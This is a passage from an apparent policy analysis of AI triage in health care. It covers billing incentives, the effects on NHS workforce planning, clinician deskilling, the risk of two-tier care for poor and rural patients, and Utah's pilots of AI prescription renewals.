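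Remote monitoring offers firmer evidence. After Medicare introduced new billing codes for devices that send patients' readings to a clinic, its payments for the service rose from $15 million in 2019 to more than $300 million in 2022. The pandemic sped up this growth, some of which surely helped patients. But the health department's inspector general found that about 43% of the patients hadn't received every part of the service, which raised doubts about whether clinics were using it as intended. Landi (2026) reports in *CMS finalizes steeper Medicare physician pay cuts for 2027* that CMS has since moved to restrict outside companies that run monitoring for doctors, but backed off from doing so immediately.

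The evidence on telehealth is more reassuring, since Mafi and colleagues found no significant rise in visits even under fee-for-service. But AI triage is more like a monitoring device than a video call, because it can produce extra billable work with little extra staff time. Most payment in the United States is still fee-for-service, so a surge in billing looks like the nearer risk there once insurers start paying for AI contacts. That surge might even protect doctors' jobs for a while if payers require a doctor's name on every bill.

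## How the clinical workforce could shrink over years

A change in payment rules can alter how many clinicians a practice wants within a year or two. The size of a profession changes far more slowly, because a British GP trains for about ten years and may then work for thirty. AI triage could therefore lead to fewer clinicians in the 2040s even if it barely changes clinicians' hours in the 2020s.

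In the long run, a profession's size equals the number of people who join each year times the average number of years they stay. If 1,000 doctors start work each year and stay for 30 years, there will be 30,000 doctors. If the intake drops to 800, the total falls only to 28,000 after ten years, and eventually to 24,000. When a government cuts medical school places, this decline starts ten years later because training takes that long. If a government made the cut in 2027 because it expected too much of AI, it would see little wrong until the late 2030s, and the extra GPs it then trained would qualify in the late 2040s.

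AI could reduce the number of new clinicians if governments fund fewer training places or students avoid the work. Clinicians could also leave the profession earlier if AI makes their work harder. Those who remain could lose skills, which would make it difficult to go back to working without AI.

### England's plan for fewer staff than projected

England's first long-term NHS workforce plan, published in 2023, aimed to double medical school places and nearly double nurse training places by 2031–32. The UK government elected in 2024 rejected the staff growth this implied. *Fit for the future* (2025), its 10-year health plan, forecasts fewer NHS staff in 2035 than the 2023 plan projected. The government also expects technology to free staff time worth £13 billion. That figure is the value of the hours freed, so the Treasury saves money only if the NHS then employs fewer people than it otherwise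 would.

In the health plan, the government promises 1,000 more specialty training posts over three years and pairs online advice in the NHS App with "thousands more GPs". So it presents AI triage in front-line care as a complement to doctors, and expects most of the staff savings to come from elsewhere.

A separate workforce plan will contain the detailed numbers. The Financial Times saw a draft in May 2026, and the figures below come from three accounts of the draft: pharmaphorum's *Doctors dismayed by report of NHS AI proposal*, Pulse's *NHS workforce plan must ensure GP numbers rise at faster rate*, and the Royal College of Nursing's *NHS workforce plan 'must be paused'* (2026).

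| | 2023 plan | Leaked draft |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in NHS staff | 2.6% to 2.9% a year | 1.1% to 2% a year |
| Additional nurses over a decade | 170,000 to 190,000 | 50,000 |
| GPs | 4% more fully qualified GPs by 2036–37 | Up to 23% more by 2035 than in the 2023 plan |

After ten years at the draft's rates, the NHS would have 12% to 22% more staff than today, compared with 29% to 33% more under the 2023 plan. The workforce would be 6% to 16% smaller than planned. Nurses would lose most of their planned growth, while GPs would gain at the expense of hospital staff. (Pulse quotes the draft as calling for up to 49,000 "more" GPs, but this is probably a total, since England has roughly 40,000 full-time GPs and trainees now.)

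The draft attributes the lower numbers partly to treating more people outside hospital and partly to technology. According to pharmaphorum, it says AI could "completely substitute" for some roles, and that AI could also frame a consultation and highlight a patient's level of risk, which are both things AI triage does.

To provide the same care with slower staff growth, the NHS would have to raise output per worker by 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points a year on top of any improvement the 2023 plan assumed. The Health Foundation's *Getting the next workforce plan right* (2026) shows how ambitious that is. NHS productivity grew by an average of 0.6% a year between 1996–97 and 2018–19. The government's target is 2% a year for three years, some of which could come from regaining productivity lost in the pandemic. Experts consulted by the foundation and the NHS's Strategy Unit in 2025 expected growth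 of 0.7% a year over five years and 1.0% a year over ten.

The government announced the smaller workforce before publishing its reasoning. When a member of parliament asked for the productivity assumptions, the health minister Karin Smyth replied in a written answer that the workforce plan would set out the key ones by the end of 2025 (*NHS: Staff*, Smyth, 2025). A month later, in the call for evidence for the UK government's *10 Year Workforce Plan* (2025), officials asked outside organisations what they assumed about how digital care would affect staff numbers. The plan is now due in the new year, according to PoliticsHome's *The NHS workforce debate is focused on the wrong questions* (2026). England has had three health secretaries since the draft was written, so the draft's figures may well change.

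Even if AI works as hoped, the time it saves may not go to patient care. The Health Foundation asked clinical staff how they would use a spare hour. Only 27% chose patient care or other clinical work, while 17% would cut their overtime. When offered three hours, they most often chose to improve the service. The foundation also looked at the scheme that pays for pharmacists, physiotherapists and other staff in general practice. The number of these staff has more than quadrupled since 2019, but appointments have grown much less, and the data don't suggest that GPs and nurses used the time they gained to see more patients.

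In June 2026 six health unions and professional bodies, including the RCN and the British Medical Association, asked the government to pause the workforce plan, arguing that it risked overstating AI's near-term savings. Their members' jobs and pay are at stake, but organisations with less to lose have similar concerns. The King's Fund, a health think tank, calls lower staff growth a valid political choice that the government must justify with realistic assumptions. The public spending watchdog, NAO (2026), advises departments to avoid over-optimistic productivity assumptions and to plan for the staffing changes AI will require. The Health Foundation recommends regular reviews, so that planners can change training numbers as evidence comes in. Reviews would help, but if too few GPs are trained, it would still take ten years to replace the missing ones.

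England has usually made up for training too few people by recruiting abroad. The government wants to cut the share of recruits from outside the UK from 34% to 10% by 2035. The share of newly registered nurses who trained abroad has been above 10% in every year since 1990–91. If the government meets its target but trains too few clinicians because it overestimated AI, the shortage will be much harder to fill.

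Tight budgets are already slowing recruitment. The RCN reports that the NHS in England added only 1,200 staff in the year to March 2026, the smallest increase in 13 years and far below even the lowest rate in the leaked draft. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that the chancellor announced a review of NHS productivity and AI in October as part of an effort to reduce spending. A health service this short of money could adopt optimistic assumptions about AI because it can't afford to plan on cautious ones.

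### Whether students will still apply

A student who starts medical school at 18 may still be practising at 60. Students who expect software to take over clinical work during that time may choose other careers, even if the forecast is wrong. If enough do, the resulting shortage would give health systems another reason to buy the software, which could make the forecast partly come true.

A fall in applicants would affect nursing sooner than medicine. British nursing had about three applicants for each place in 2014 and two in 2024, according to the UK government's health plan, and 11% of student nurses and midwives don't finish their courses. Most of the decline in applicants came before chatbots worked well, so AI can't have caused much of it, but a further fall would soon leave places empty.

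Doctors face the opposite problem. Applications for postgraduate training posts in Britain rose from 1.9 per post in 2019 to nearly five in 2024. One doctor can make several applications, so there are fewer than five doctors for every post. Even so, many could lose interest before the NHS trained any fewer, because the number of government-funded posts limits training more than the number of applicants does. Even qualified GPs can have trouble finding work. Of the four GPs who commented under Pulse's article, one wrote that there were no jobs in primary care and another that work was drying up in many areas. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that a shortage of care doesn't always mean a shortage of doctors.

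### Harder days and fewer simple cases

A GP might see patients for five hours a day, split between ten simple visits of 10 minutes each and ten complicated visits of 20 minutes each. If software handles five of the simple visits and the practice fills the 50 free minutes with complicated ones, the GP still works five hours, but complicated visits take up five sixths of that time instead of two thirds.

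Some doctors would enjoy this more, but others would work fewer days or retire early. If the average career fell from 30 years to 27, the profession would end up 10% smaller with the same number of training places. In a 2022 survey of ten countries that the Health Foundation cites, 71% of British GPs already called their job very or extremely stressful, and around a third of the most stressed planned to stop seeing patients regularly.

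Other kinds of AI might lengthen careers. *Building an AI-Ready America*, Talbert's written testimony to the US Congress in 2026, describes a study of 263 clinicians who used AI scribes, which listen to a visit and write the notes. The share with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. In a randomised trial of 238 physicians, scribes also reduced work exhaustion. But AI triage takes away the easy patients rather than the paperwork, so a doctor who gets both tools could find the job better or worse.

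Trainees need easy patients for a different reason, which is to learn what ordinary illness looks like. Suppose a trainee would see 100 people with sore throats, two of them seriously ill. If software handles 80 of the mild cases, she sees only 20 people, and two are still seriously ill. Serious illness now accounts for one in ten of the sore throats she sees instead of one in 50. With fewer mild cases to learn from, she may come to suspect serious illness too often and refer too many people to hospital.

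In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) distinguish three ways AI could harm clinical skill. Trainees may never acquire the basics ("never-skilling"), experienced clinicians may lose abilities (deskilling), and either group may learn the software's mistakes ("mis-skilling"). They consider it an open question whether any of these will happen across a whole specialty.

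### Doctors who got used to AI

Deskilling has the most direct evidence, though there is little of it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, searched for studies of clinicians who worked without AI after getting used to it, and found only one that showed a loss of skill. In that study, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. They measured how often doctors working without the software found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

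In the three months before their centres introduced AI, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was not randomised. If doctors kept the AI for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer growths to find. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a decline, but they couldn't rule out this explanation or a change over time unrelated to AI. Newer doctors may respond differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with AI performed better in later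 colonoscopies, but they studied only six people.

The six-point fall can't be used to estimate how much skill doctors would lose with AI triage, because the two tasks require different skills. Spotting a growth on a moving image depends on attention, and a doctor who relies on a highlighted box may look less carefully. Triage depends on asking the right questions and noticing when an answer doesn't fit. The loss could be larger in triage, because the Polish doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, while AI triage can take over whole conversations. It could also be smaller, because GPs would still take histories from the patients the software passes on.

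Fading skills would reduce the workforce indirectly. Health systems pay clinicians to catch errors in AI triage. If nurses who seldom triage patients themselves become worse at it than the software, their review adds cost without making patients safer, and managers have a good argument for dropping it. Once those posts are gone, few people will be able to do the work if the software fails or its price rises.

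### Official forecasts of growth

Official US forecasts still show clinical jobs increasing. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projected in 2025 that the number of nurse practitioners would grow by about 40% between 2024 and 2034, and the number of physicians by about 3%. Such projections mostly extend existing trends, so they are weak evidence about the effects of a new technology. The gap between the two professions is more informative because it suggests that employers want many more clinicians but mainly cheaper ones, and software costs even less than nurse practitioners do.

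Talbert argues that health systems will use AI's savings to address unmet demand, because the United States faces large shortages of doctors and nurses. He leads a university department that trains people for jobs in health AI, and most of his evidence concerns AI scribes and other tools that leave the clinician in charge. He concedes that little long-term evidence exists on whether AI displaces health workers.

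### Is radiology a guide?

People who doubt that AI will replace doctors often point to radiology. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists, because software would soon read scans better than they did. Radiology now uses AI widely, but American hospitals have added training posts and still struggle to fill vacancies. Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, according to Beger and colleagues. If planners and students had followed Hinton's advice, both countries would now have a much larger shortage of radiologists.

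AI has saved radiologists time in European breast screening, where two radiologists usually read each scan. In the Swedish MASAI trial, screening with AI support needed 44% less reading than screening with two readers, and Talbert reports that it found about 29% more cancers. A British trial in which AI replaced the second reader cut human reading by 46% with equivalent accuracy. Both savings are close to half because the software largely did the job of one of the two readers, but front-line care rarely has a second clinician to replace.

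The effect on jobs depends on how much of radiologists' work the saving applies to. Suppose a country needs 100 radiologists and has 70. If reading breast scans takes up a tenth of their time, a 44% saving on that task lowers the need to about 96, and the shortage falls only from 30 to about 26. If AI saved 44% of all their work, the country would need only 56, and 14 of its 70 radiologists would be surplus. Radiologists have kept their jobs so far partly because AI has handled a limited range of tasks during a severe shortage.

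Demand can also grow. When hospitals adopted digital image storage and voice recognition, radiologists read more scans instead of working less. Korchi expects AI to have the same effect and the profession to expand. Beger, who works for the imaging company GE HealthCare, expects fewer radiologists, with harder and better jobs. Agten expects the profession to split into a small elite who handle the most difficult cases, others who do hands-on procedures, and a large group who check AI reports remotely for little more than a trainee's pay. A doctor who signs off 1,200 AI triage contacts a week would have much the same job as that last group.

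Radiology and front-line care both have shortages and some work that needs a person in the room, and in both the law usually requires a clinician to take responsibility. But each additional scan has so far given a radiologist another report to sign, and a radiologist remained accountable for the result in both breast-screening trials. An additional conversation with AI triage, however, may end without any clinician seeing it. Radiology is therefore a good guide to intake software, which leaves the decision to a doctor, but a poor guide to software that resolves problems alone.

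### Triage nurses and call handlers

Nurses and call handlers who sort patients by phone are at greater risk of losing work than doctors because triage is most of their job. If software took over half of all triage calls, a nurse who spends 90% of her shift on them would lose 45% of her work, while a GP who spends 10% of the day on them would lose 5%.

Call handlers without a clinical qualification are probably the most likely to be replaced. On lines like NHS 111, they mostly read out questions from a computer program and enter the answers, which conversational software can now do by itself. Talbert predicts something similar for American scheduling, billing and other office staff in health care. He expects their numbers to fall more through attrition and changes in hiring than through sudden layoffs.

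Attrition can shrink a workforce quickly. About 10% of staff in NHS hospital and community services leave each year. If a triage line with 100 nurses lost nurses at that rate and replaced none, it would have 59 after five years. There would be no redundancies for a union to fight, which may be why the dispute in England is about a plan rather than layoffs. The six organisations that wrote to the government in June, including the RCN and the union Unite, were objecting to the possibility that the NHS would never create some new posts.

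A nurse whose triage line closes can look for work on a ward or in a clinic. Around 43% of nurses who leave the NHS keep nursing elsewhere in health and care, according to the Health Foundation, so their skills are in demand. But the leaked draft would create 120,000 to 140,000 fewer new nursing posts than the 2023 plan, leaving fewer jobs to move to. Some nurses also take phone work because they can no longer manage the physical demands of a ward, so a ward vacancy would not help them.

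## Who gets software and who gets a clinician

Some patients can lose their doctor even if a country's total clinician hours stay the same. If better-off patients kept seeing clinicians while everyone else got mainly software, the country would have two-tier care. Whether AI triage leads to this depends on who uses it and what care they would have had without it.

### The two-tier argument and the reply

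Carrie Henning-Smith, co-director of the University of Minnesota's Rural Health Research Center, objects to making an AI avatar a patient's first and only provider. In Michigan Public's *Dr. Oz pushes AI avatars as a fix for rural health care* (2026), she says this would remove trust, comfort and continuity, and that rural people would be the "guinea pigs". In a book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale expects the lower tiers of medical care to be the first with purely automated diagnosis, and he can imagine cheaper insurance plans luring people into those tiers.

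Payers have an economic reason to offer poor and rural patients software instead of clinicians. Poor patients are on average sicker than others, and rural patients live far apart, so serving either group with clinicians is expensive. Both groups also have little power to refuse what a payer offers. Once a cheap service counts as care, the payer has less reason to fund a clinic as well, while patients with money can still pay to see a doctor.

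Supporters reply that many people have no doctor for AI triage to replace. Doctronic's founders argue, according to Axios, that the greatest risk is to keep relying on a system that can't meet demand. More than 190 American rural hospitals closed between 2005 and early 2024, about a tenth of the total. The IMF's *AI's Healing Powers* (2023) reports that India has about seven doctors for every 10,000 people, compared with 36 in the United States. In such places, a service that is much worse than a doctor may still be much better than nothing, and withholding it doesn't get people a doctor.

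Both sides can be right about the same county at different times. Suppose 1,000 people there need care in a given year. A doctor sees 600 of them and 400 go without. Count each person a doctor treats as one unit of benefit and each person who uses software as half a unit:

- If software serves the 400 and the clinic carries on, the total rises from 600 to 800.
- If the payer then closes the clinic and everyone uses software, the total falls to 500, which is less than before the software arrived.
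- The county breaks even if two thirds of the doctor's patients are left with software instead.

In a county where a doctor saw only 200 of the 1,000, software would raise the total to 500 even if the clinic closed. The reply is therefore strongest where care is scarcest. But adding up benefits this way favors software, because one person's gain can offset another's loss. The people who lose their doctor may include the sickest, for whom software is probably worth less than half as much as a doctor.

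So besides a shortage of clinicians, defenders of AI triage have to show that the software does its users more good than harm, that serious cases reach a clinician, and that payers keep funding existing clinics. Critics have to show that the software displaces care people already have or would soon have got.

### Who chose earlier services

Patients who seek out a new remote service have mostly been better off than average. Jain and Mehrotra (2020), in *Comparison of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine Visits With Primary Care Visits*, studied 35,131 visits to one American company in the last three months of 2019. Patients filled in an online form, which a clinician read before deciding whether to prescribe. The researchers compared where the patients lived with the population of the 20 states the company served.

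| Type of area | Share of visits | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| Urban | 85.0% | 75.4% |
| Highest-income quarter | 32.8% | 25.0% |
| Lowest-income quarter | 17.4% | 25.0% |
| Official primary care shortage area | 14.4% | 23.5% |

People in shortage areas made only a little over half as many visits per head as people elsewhere, although they had the most to gain from a remote clinician. The company didn't accept insurance for visits, so every patient paid out of pocket. Urinary infections, erectile dysfunction and contraception accounted for 87% of visits, and 63% were outside office hours. These patients seem to have been buying convenience and privacy more than access to a doctor they couldn't otherwise see. A company that took insurance or treated more conditions might have attracted different people.

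Price can't be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appeared in Sweden, where public money paid for most of each consultation. Dahlstrand and Farrokhnia, in *Socioeconomic, medical and demographic characteristics of early adopters of digital primary care*, studied all 378,000 people who consulted Kry between 2016 and 2018. Users were younger, more urban and more educated than the population, and first-generation immigrants used the service less. These differences were moderate, though. Close to half of adult users had incomes below the national median, and people with two foreign-born parents were slightly over-represented. In the region of Skåne, young users had more previous diagnoses and clinic appointments than young people who didn't use Kry, so they weren't just healthy people with trivial questions. Older users had fewer than older people who didn't use it.

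Dahlgren (2022), in *Do patients behave as expected on a healthcare market in transition?*, found a stronger skew in use in the records of 2.0 million Stockholm residents. Young, highly educated, high-income and Swedish-born people used telemedicine much more than others. She warns that online consultations could move resources from patients with complex needs to those with simpler conditions that suit a video call. Poorer patients could lose clinician time even if they never use telemedicine, because online companies and clinics hire from the same pool of doctors.

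Free chatbots have spread more evenly. In a poll published in June, KFF (2026) found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier, and the share was about three in ten across income and education groups. But the reasons for using chatbots differ by income. Raynes and Maese report that 32% of recent users in households earning less than $24,000 a year had turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit, compared with 2% in households earning $180,000 or more. In its March poll, KFF (2026) found that a quarter of users with incomes below $40,000 gave the lack of a regular provider or an appointment as a major reason.

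Well-off and poor people can therefore use chatbots at equal rates and still have unequal access to clinicians. A well-off person asks a chatbot about a lump and then decides whether to see a doctor, while a poor person may ask because they can't see one. In the second case, the person still has no clinician, even though the chatbot takes no work from clinicians, because there was no visit for it to replace.

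The difference is clearest in mental health. According to KFF data cited by the policy group Texas 2036, 40% of uninsured adults used AI for health information in the past year, compared with 31% of insured adults. KFF found no difference by insurance for physical health alone, but 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health, compared with 14% of insured adults. Some of this gap reflects age, since uninsured people tend to be younger, but a course of therapy also costs far more than a single visit for a sore throat.

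People far from a hospital use chatbots too. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) counts more than 580,000 health messages a week to ChatGPT from parts of the United States more than a 30-minute drive from a general hospital. This count can't show whether people there use ChatGPT more than others do, or what they did next.

### AI services for homeless patients

Patients chose the service in all these cases. In California, Akido, a company that runs clinics and street medicine teams, has instead taken an AI service to homeless people, who have very few alternatives. LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?* describes how the software, ScopeAI, works. An outreach worker without medical training interviews the patient, and the software uses the conversation to suggest further questions and propose diagnoses, tests and medicines. A doctor reviews the proposal remotely,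 usually the same day, and approves it, changes it or arranges to see the patient. Medi-Cal, California's version of Medicaid, pays for the care.

Akido's teams have used the software with more than 5,000 patients in Los Angeles County since 2023. The company says each street doctor can now look after about 350 patients, up from 200. Each patient then gets 43% less of a doctor's time on average, though more time with an outreach worker. People who had no doctor still gain. In a survey by the University of California, San Francisco, only 39% of homeless Californians had a primary care provider, and nearly a quarter had gone without medical care they needed in the previous six months.

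Brett Feldman, who directs a street medicine team at the University of Southern California, doubts that the design suits homeless patients. He recently treated a man with scabies, for which he would normally prescribe a body wash. The man had no shower, so Feldman gave him tablets to take in two doses a week apart. Feldman had to decide whether the man could keep the second dose safe, could get to a pharmacy, or would be in the same place a week later. He argues that neither software nor a doctor who hadn't seen where the man lived could make that judgement.

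A well-trained outreach worker might notice the missing shower and tell the remote doctor, so the objection isn't decisive. The larger disagreement is that Feldman compares ScopeAI with a doctor who visits the encampment, while Akido compares it with no visit. Far too few doctors visit encampments, so Akido's comparison fits most patients better now. It would fit less well if Medi-Cal started paying for ScopeAI instead of teams like Feldman's. By the company's figures, 3,500 patients need ten doctors with ScopeAI instead of 17 or 18, and a payer could respond by reaching more people or by funding fewer doctors.

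ScopeAI's other early users include ride-share drivers in New York and women who are or have been in prison. Akido is now extending it across 100 clinics with access to a population of a million, according to Healthcare Innovation's *A Growing Akido Calls Itself First AI-Native Health System in US*. If Akido's better-off patients get the same service, the only difference will be that poor patients got it first. Stella Tran, who researches AI companies for a California health foundation's investment fund, told LAist she worries instead that wealthy communities will get the benefits if providers who serve vulnerable patients are left out.

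### Washington's plans for rural care

Mehmet Oz, who heads CMS, said in early 2026 that "AI-based avatars" were the best way to help some rural communities. He also said AI could multiply doctors' reach fivefold or more, whereas Akido claims less than a twofold increase. CMS later told NPR that Oz meant tools to extend clinicians' reach, not replace them. Oz had not published a plan for the avatars.

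Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told senators that AI nurses could give rural patients "concierge care", according to KFF Health News' *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*. The phrase normally means paying extra for a doctor who has few patients, which is close to the opposite of what he proposes.

The money comes from the Rural Health Transformation Program, which gives states $50 billion over five years. Congress created the program in a law that it expects to cut Medicaid spending by more than $900 billion over ten years. The new money replaces only about a twentieth of that cut, though not all of the cut will fall on rural areas. Phillip Mues, who oversees technology at a hospital in rural Nebraska, thinks AI will reduce the burden on staff without replacing them. He also thinks a hospital near closure probably can't save enough with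 AI to stay open.

Most states' plans for AI are more modest than the officials' speeches. KFF Health News found that states want to use it for medical notes, billing codes, referrals and insurers' approvals, none of which replaces a clinician with software. Some plans reach patients directly. Kentucky will explore chatbots for health coaching, and Utah is interested in paying for AI prescription renewals.

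In principle, AI is most likely to add to care in rural areas, where the shortage of doctors is worst, but only as long as someone pays the doctors. Henning-Smith points out that a nurse's or doctor's salary stays in a rural town, while software fees go to a distant company. A town that lost a clinician would therefore lose income as well as care.

It may be hard to find out whether AI adds to care or replaces clinicians. KFF Health News cites a count of only 26 peer-reviewed studies of AI in rural health care between 2010 and April 2025, few of which looked at outcomes. CMS has no reporting requirements specific to AI, and many states' applications mention tracking only how widely clinics adopt it. Vermont will ask clinics that get AI scribes how many clinicians and patients use them, but not how much time they save. Texas will require organisations to track cost savings, which a clinic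 could achieve by cutting staff. To find out, states would need to record how many clinicians each area has and how long patients wait for them.

### Patients whom software may serve less well

A cheaper form of triage does the most harm if it works worst for the people who depend on it. Alamoudi and colleagues report that symptom checkers often disagree with clinicians, particularly about patients who have several illnesses or are using a language that isn't their own. Few studies of AI triage give separate results by age, ethnicity, language or income, and hardly any give results for combinations of these.

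A triage system's average score can hide a large difference between groups of patients. Suppose a tenth of a system's users are not native speakers, and it recognises 72% of their emergencies and 92% of everyone else's. It recognises 90% of emergencies overall, yet misses them three and a half times as often among non-native speakers. In a trial of 1,000 people with 50 emergencies, only about five would involve non-native speakers, far too few to reveal the problem. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest that health systems could review any triage system whose gap between groups exceeds a set limit, such as five percentage points.

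Evidence from early users is a poor guide to how safe a service will be for poorer and sicker patients. In Jain and Mehrotra's data, 14% of the online patients reported another illness, compared with 64% of people who saw a primary care doctor for the same three problems. Only 1% of the online patients were over 65, compared with 35% of those who saw a doctor. A company could have an excellent record with online patients like these and do much worse with a 75-year-old who has diabetes, heart failure and poor eyesight. Critics quoted by the magazine POZ also say that AI tools can't determine whether a patient can afford follow-up care or get to the appointment.

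Rural patients may also differ from the people developers train and test their products on. Qian Huang, a rural health researcher at East Tennessee State University, told KFF Health News that most testing takes place at large academic hospitals, with data from urban patients. Some rural clinics and homes lack internet fast enough for the software.

Disability could make software harder or easier to use. A person with a tremor may struggle to type, while a deaf person may find a written chat much easier than a phone queue. Software can also talk with patients in many languages at any hour, a service few practices could staff. Studies that report only average results can't show whether these benefits outweigh the difficulties.

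Clinicians also triage some groups of patients less accurately than others. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of 5.3 million visits to 21 American emergency departments, where staff used a standard five-level scale. Staff under-triaged about 176,000 patients (3.3%). They under-triaged Black patients about 19% more often than white patients, and people recently in intensive care 37% more often than others. A fair test of AI triage would compare its gaps between groups with those of clinicians, rather than with perfect sorting.

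Software might narrow some of these gaps. For example, a program can check every patient's record for a recent stay in intensive care. Others could widen. Basu worries that software will treat a patient's identity, or her ability to describe illness in terms it recognises, as a stand-in for medical need. This could happen when patients leave out important symptoms, as some of the British volunteers did in their messages to chatbots. A woman who says only that she feels "off" needs someone to ask follow-up questions.

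### How two tiers can form without anyone choosing them

Charging everyone the same price to see a doctor can leave poorer patients with software, even if no official assigns them to it. Suppose two people have the same insurance plan and the same rash, and each is willing to pay up to 0.1% of their annual household income to see a doctor instead of using a free AI service. The limit is $30 for the person with an income of $30,000 and $150 for the person with an income of $150,000. If the copayment is $40, the person with the lower income uses the software and the other sees the doctor. The same happens at any copayment between $30 and $150.

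The time a visit takes has a similar effect. If the first patient earns $15 an hour without paid leave, a three-hour visit costs her $45 in wages even with no copayment, while a salaried patient may lose nothing. In England, where seeing an NHS GP is free, waiting times could instead divide patients by what they can afford. Someone facing a two-week wait can use the app today or, if they have the money, pay for a private GP.

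Practices can widen the split by how they use the time that software frees. American doctors usually earn less from a Medicaid patient than from a privately insured one. Suppose a Medicaid visit pays $75, a privately insured visit pays $120, and AI triage frees ten appointments a week. The practice in the earlier example needed new visits to pay at least $110 to profit from the software, so it would offer the ten appointments to privately insured patients. It wouldn't have to turn any Medicaid patients away, but they would get an immediate answer from the software and wait a month for an appointment.

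AI triage could also leave patients without a nearby clinician by making small clinics unprofitable. A rural clinic that needs 70 visits a week to cover its costs and gets 80 would run at a loss if software resolved 15 of them. If it closed, its remaining patients would have to travel, including those who never wanted to use software, whereas patients in a city could go to another practice nearby. A clinic with a long waiting list could fill the freed appointments and stay open, so the risk is greatest where a clinic has few patients or where many people who need care can't pay for it.

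If the software improves, patients in the lower tier who rely on it may get good diagnoses, but those with the fewest clinicians nearby would wait longest for someone to set a broken wrist or remove an appendix.

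## Policies that push AI towards supporting clinicians

Two-tier care is avoidable because governments and payers decide who may treat patients, how much to pay for each patient contact, how many clinicians a service must employ and how many students to train. Each decision changes the substitution share, the pass-on rate, review time, the price of care or the number of clinical posts. Most also require resources, often clinician time.

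### The dispute over Utah's waiver

Supervision rules mainly determine how much time clinicians spend on review. Utah Code's *Unlawful and unprofessional conduct* (2024) makes it illegal to practise a licensed profession without a licence, and Utah hasn't changed that law for AI. Instead, a 2024 act created the state's AI office, which can set aside state rules for one company for up to 12 months at a time if the agency that enforces them agrees. In the office's agreement with Doctronic, the licensing division promises not to treat the software's prescription renewals as unlicensed practice. The agreement also exempts the software from some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record for each patient. Without that record, the patient's own doctor may have to ask the same questions again. The office has since tightened its requirements on records, according to State of Utah's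 *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical licensing board.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the state on 20 April asking it to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients could spend months or years on an outdated treatment. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, eight of them physicians and three physician assistants.

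The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor still approved every renewal, so the pilot already met the normal standard of care. They said several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. They also pointed out that the board's role is advisory, objected that it had acted outside a public meeting, and invited it to examine the pilot's data.

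The state's answer is convincing for the first phase, but the board's objection matters most for the later phases, when the software would send renewals straight to the pharmacy. In its comparison, the board overrates ordinary practice, where busy clinicians often approve refills from a queue without reassessing the patients.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported suspension. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members in internal medicine, took a milder position in June, urging the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable. It also argued that a high rate of agreement between software and doctors doesn't prove safety. A doctor who sees only the answers the software collected can agree with it and miss the same problem.

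Agreement rates also don't measure the loss of useful visits. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use a prescription's expiry date to bring patients in for a check-up. The hours formula counts a missed check-up as time saved, even if the doctor would have found something serious. Utah limits how many times a patient can renew a medicine before seeing a clinician, which restores some of the lost visits.

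Pharmacists could approve some prescription renewals. A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, and Doctronic's software can't. If a state let pharmacists approve such renewals after patients had answered the software's questions, doctors would save time and a clinician would still examine the patient.

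### What full review costs

The pilot has become stricter since it began. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* says each group of medicines must now reach 250 renewals before leaving the first phase, whereas the original agreement required only 250 in total. With ten groups, doctors would approve 2,500 renewals in advance, which would take about 83 hours at two minutes each. A group of rarely used drugs could stay under full review for years.

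Patients pay $4 for a renewal, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note by the law firm Dinsmore. At the average family doctor's salary, two minutes of review costs about $4.50, so Doctronic would lose money on every renewal that a doctor checked. If doctors checked one in ten, review would cost an average of 45 cents per renewal. The company therefore has a strong commercial reason to leave the first phase. A state that made full review permanent would probably have to accept a higher price or lose the service.

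In October 2026 Utah went further and let Nolla Health's AI write initial prescriptions for acne, from $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). The AI can prescribe only low-risk creams and gels, and only to adults. At first, two doctors must approve each prescription. Nolla can move to weekly checks of prescriptions already issued once doctors agree with at least 95% of the AI's decisions and it has met all of its safety limits across hundreds of cases. After that, doctors check at least 10% each month.

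If each of the two doctors spends two minutes on a prescription, it takes four minutes of their time. Even if the service refers nobody to a doctor, it saves doctors' time only if more than 27% of its patients would otherwise have had a 15-minute visit.

The agreement thresholds look somewhat arbitrary. Nolla needs 95% agreement for acne creams, while Legion needs more than 98% for psychiatric renewals, presumably because acne creams are safer. But doctors reviewing Doctronic's cases agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other, according to the State of Utah. They agreed with 91% of the renewals Doctronic recommended, so a human doctor might well fail Legion's test. A threshold that no doctor could meet would keep full review in place indefinitely, however good the software was.

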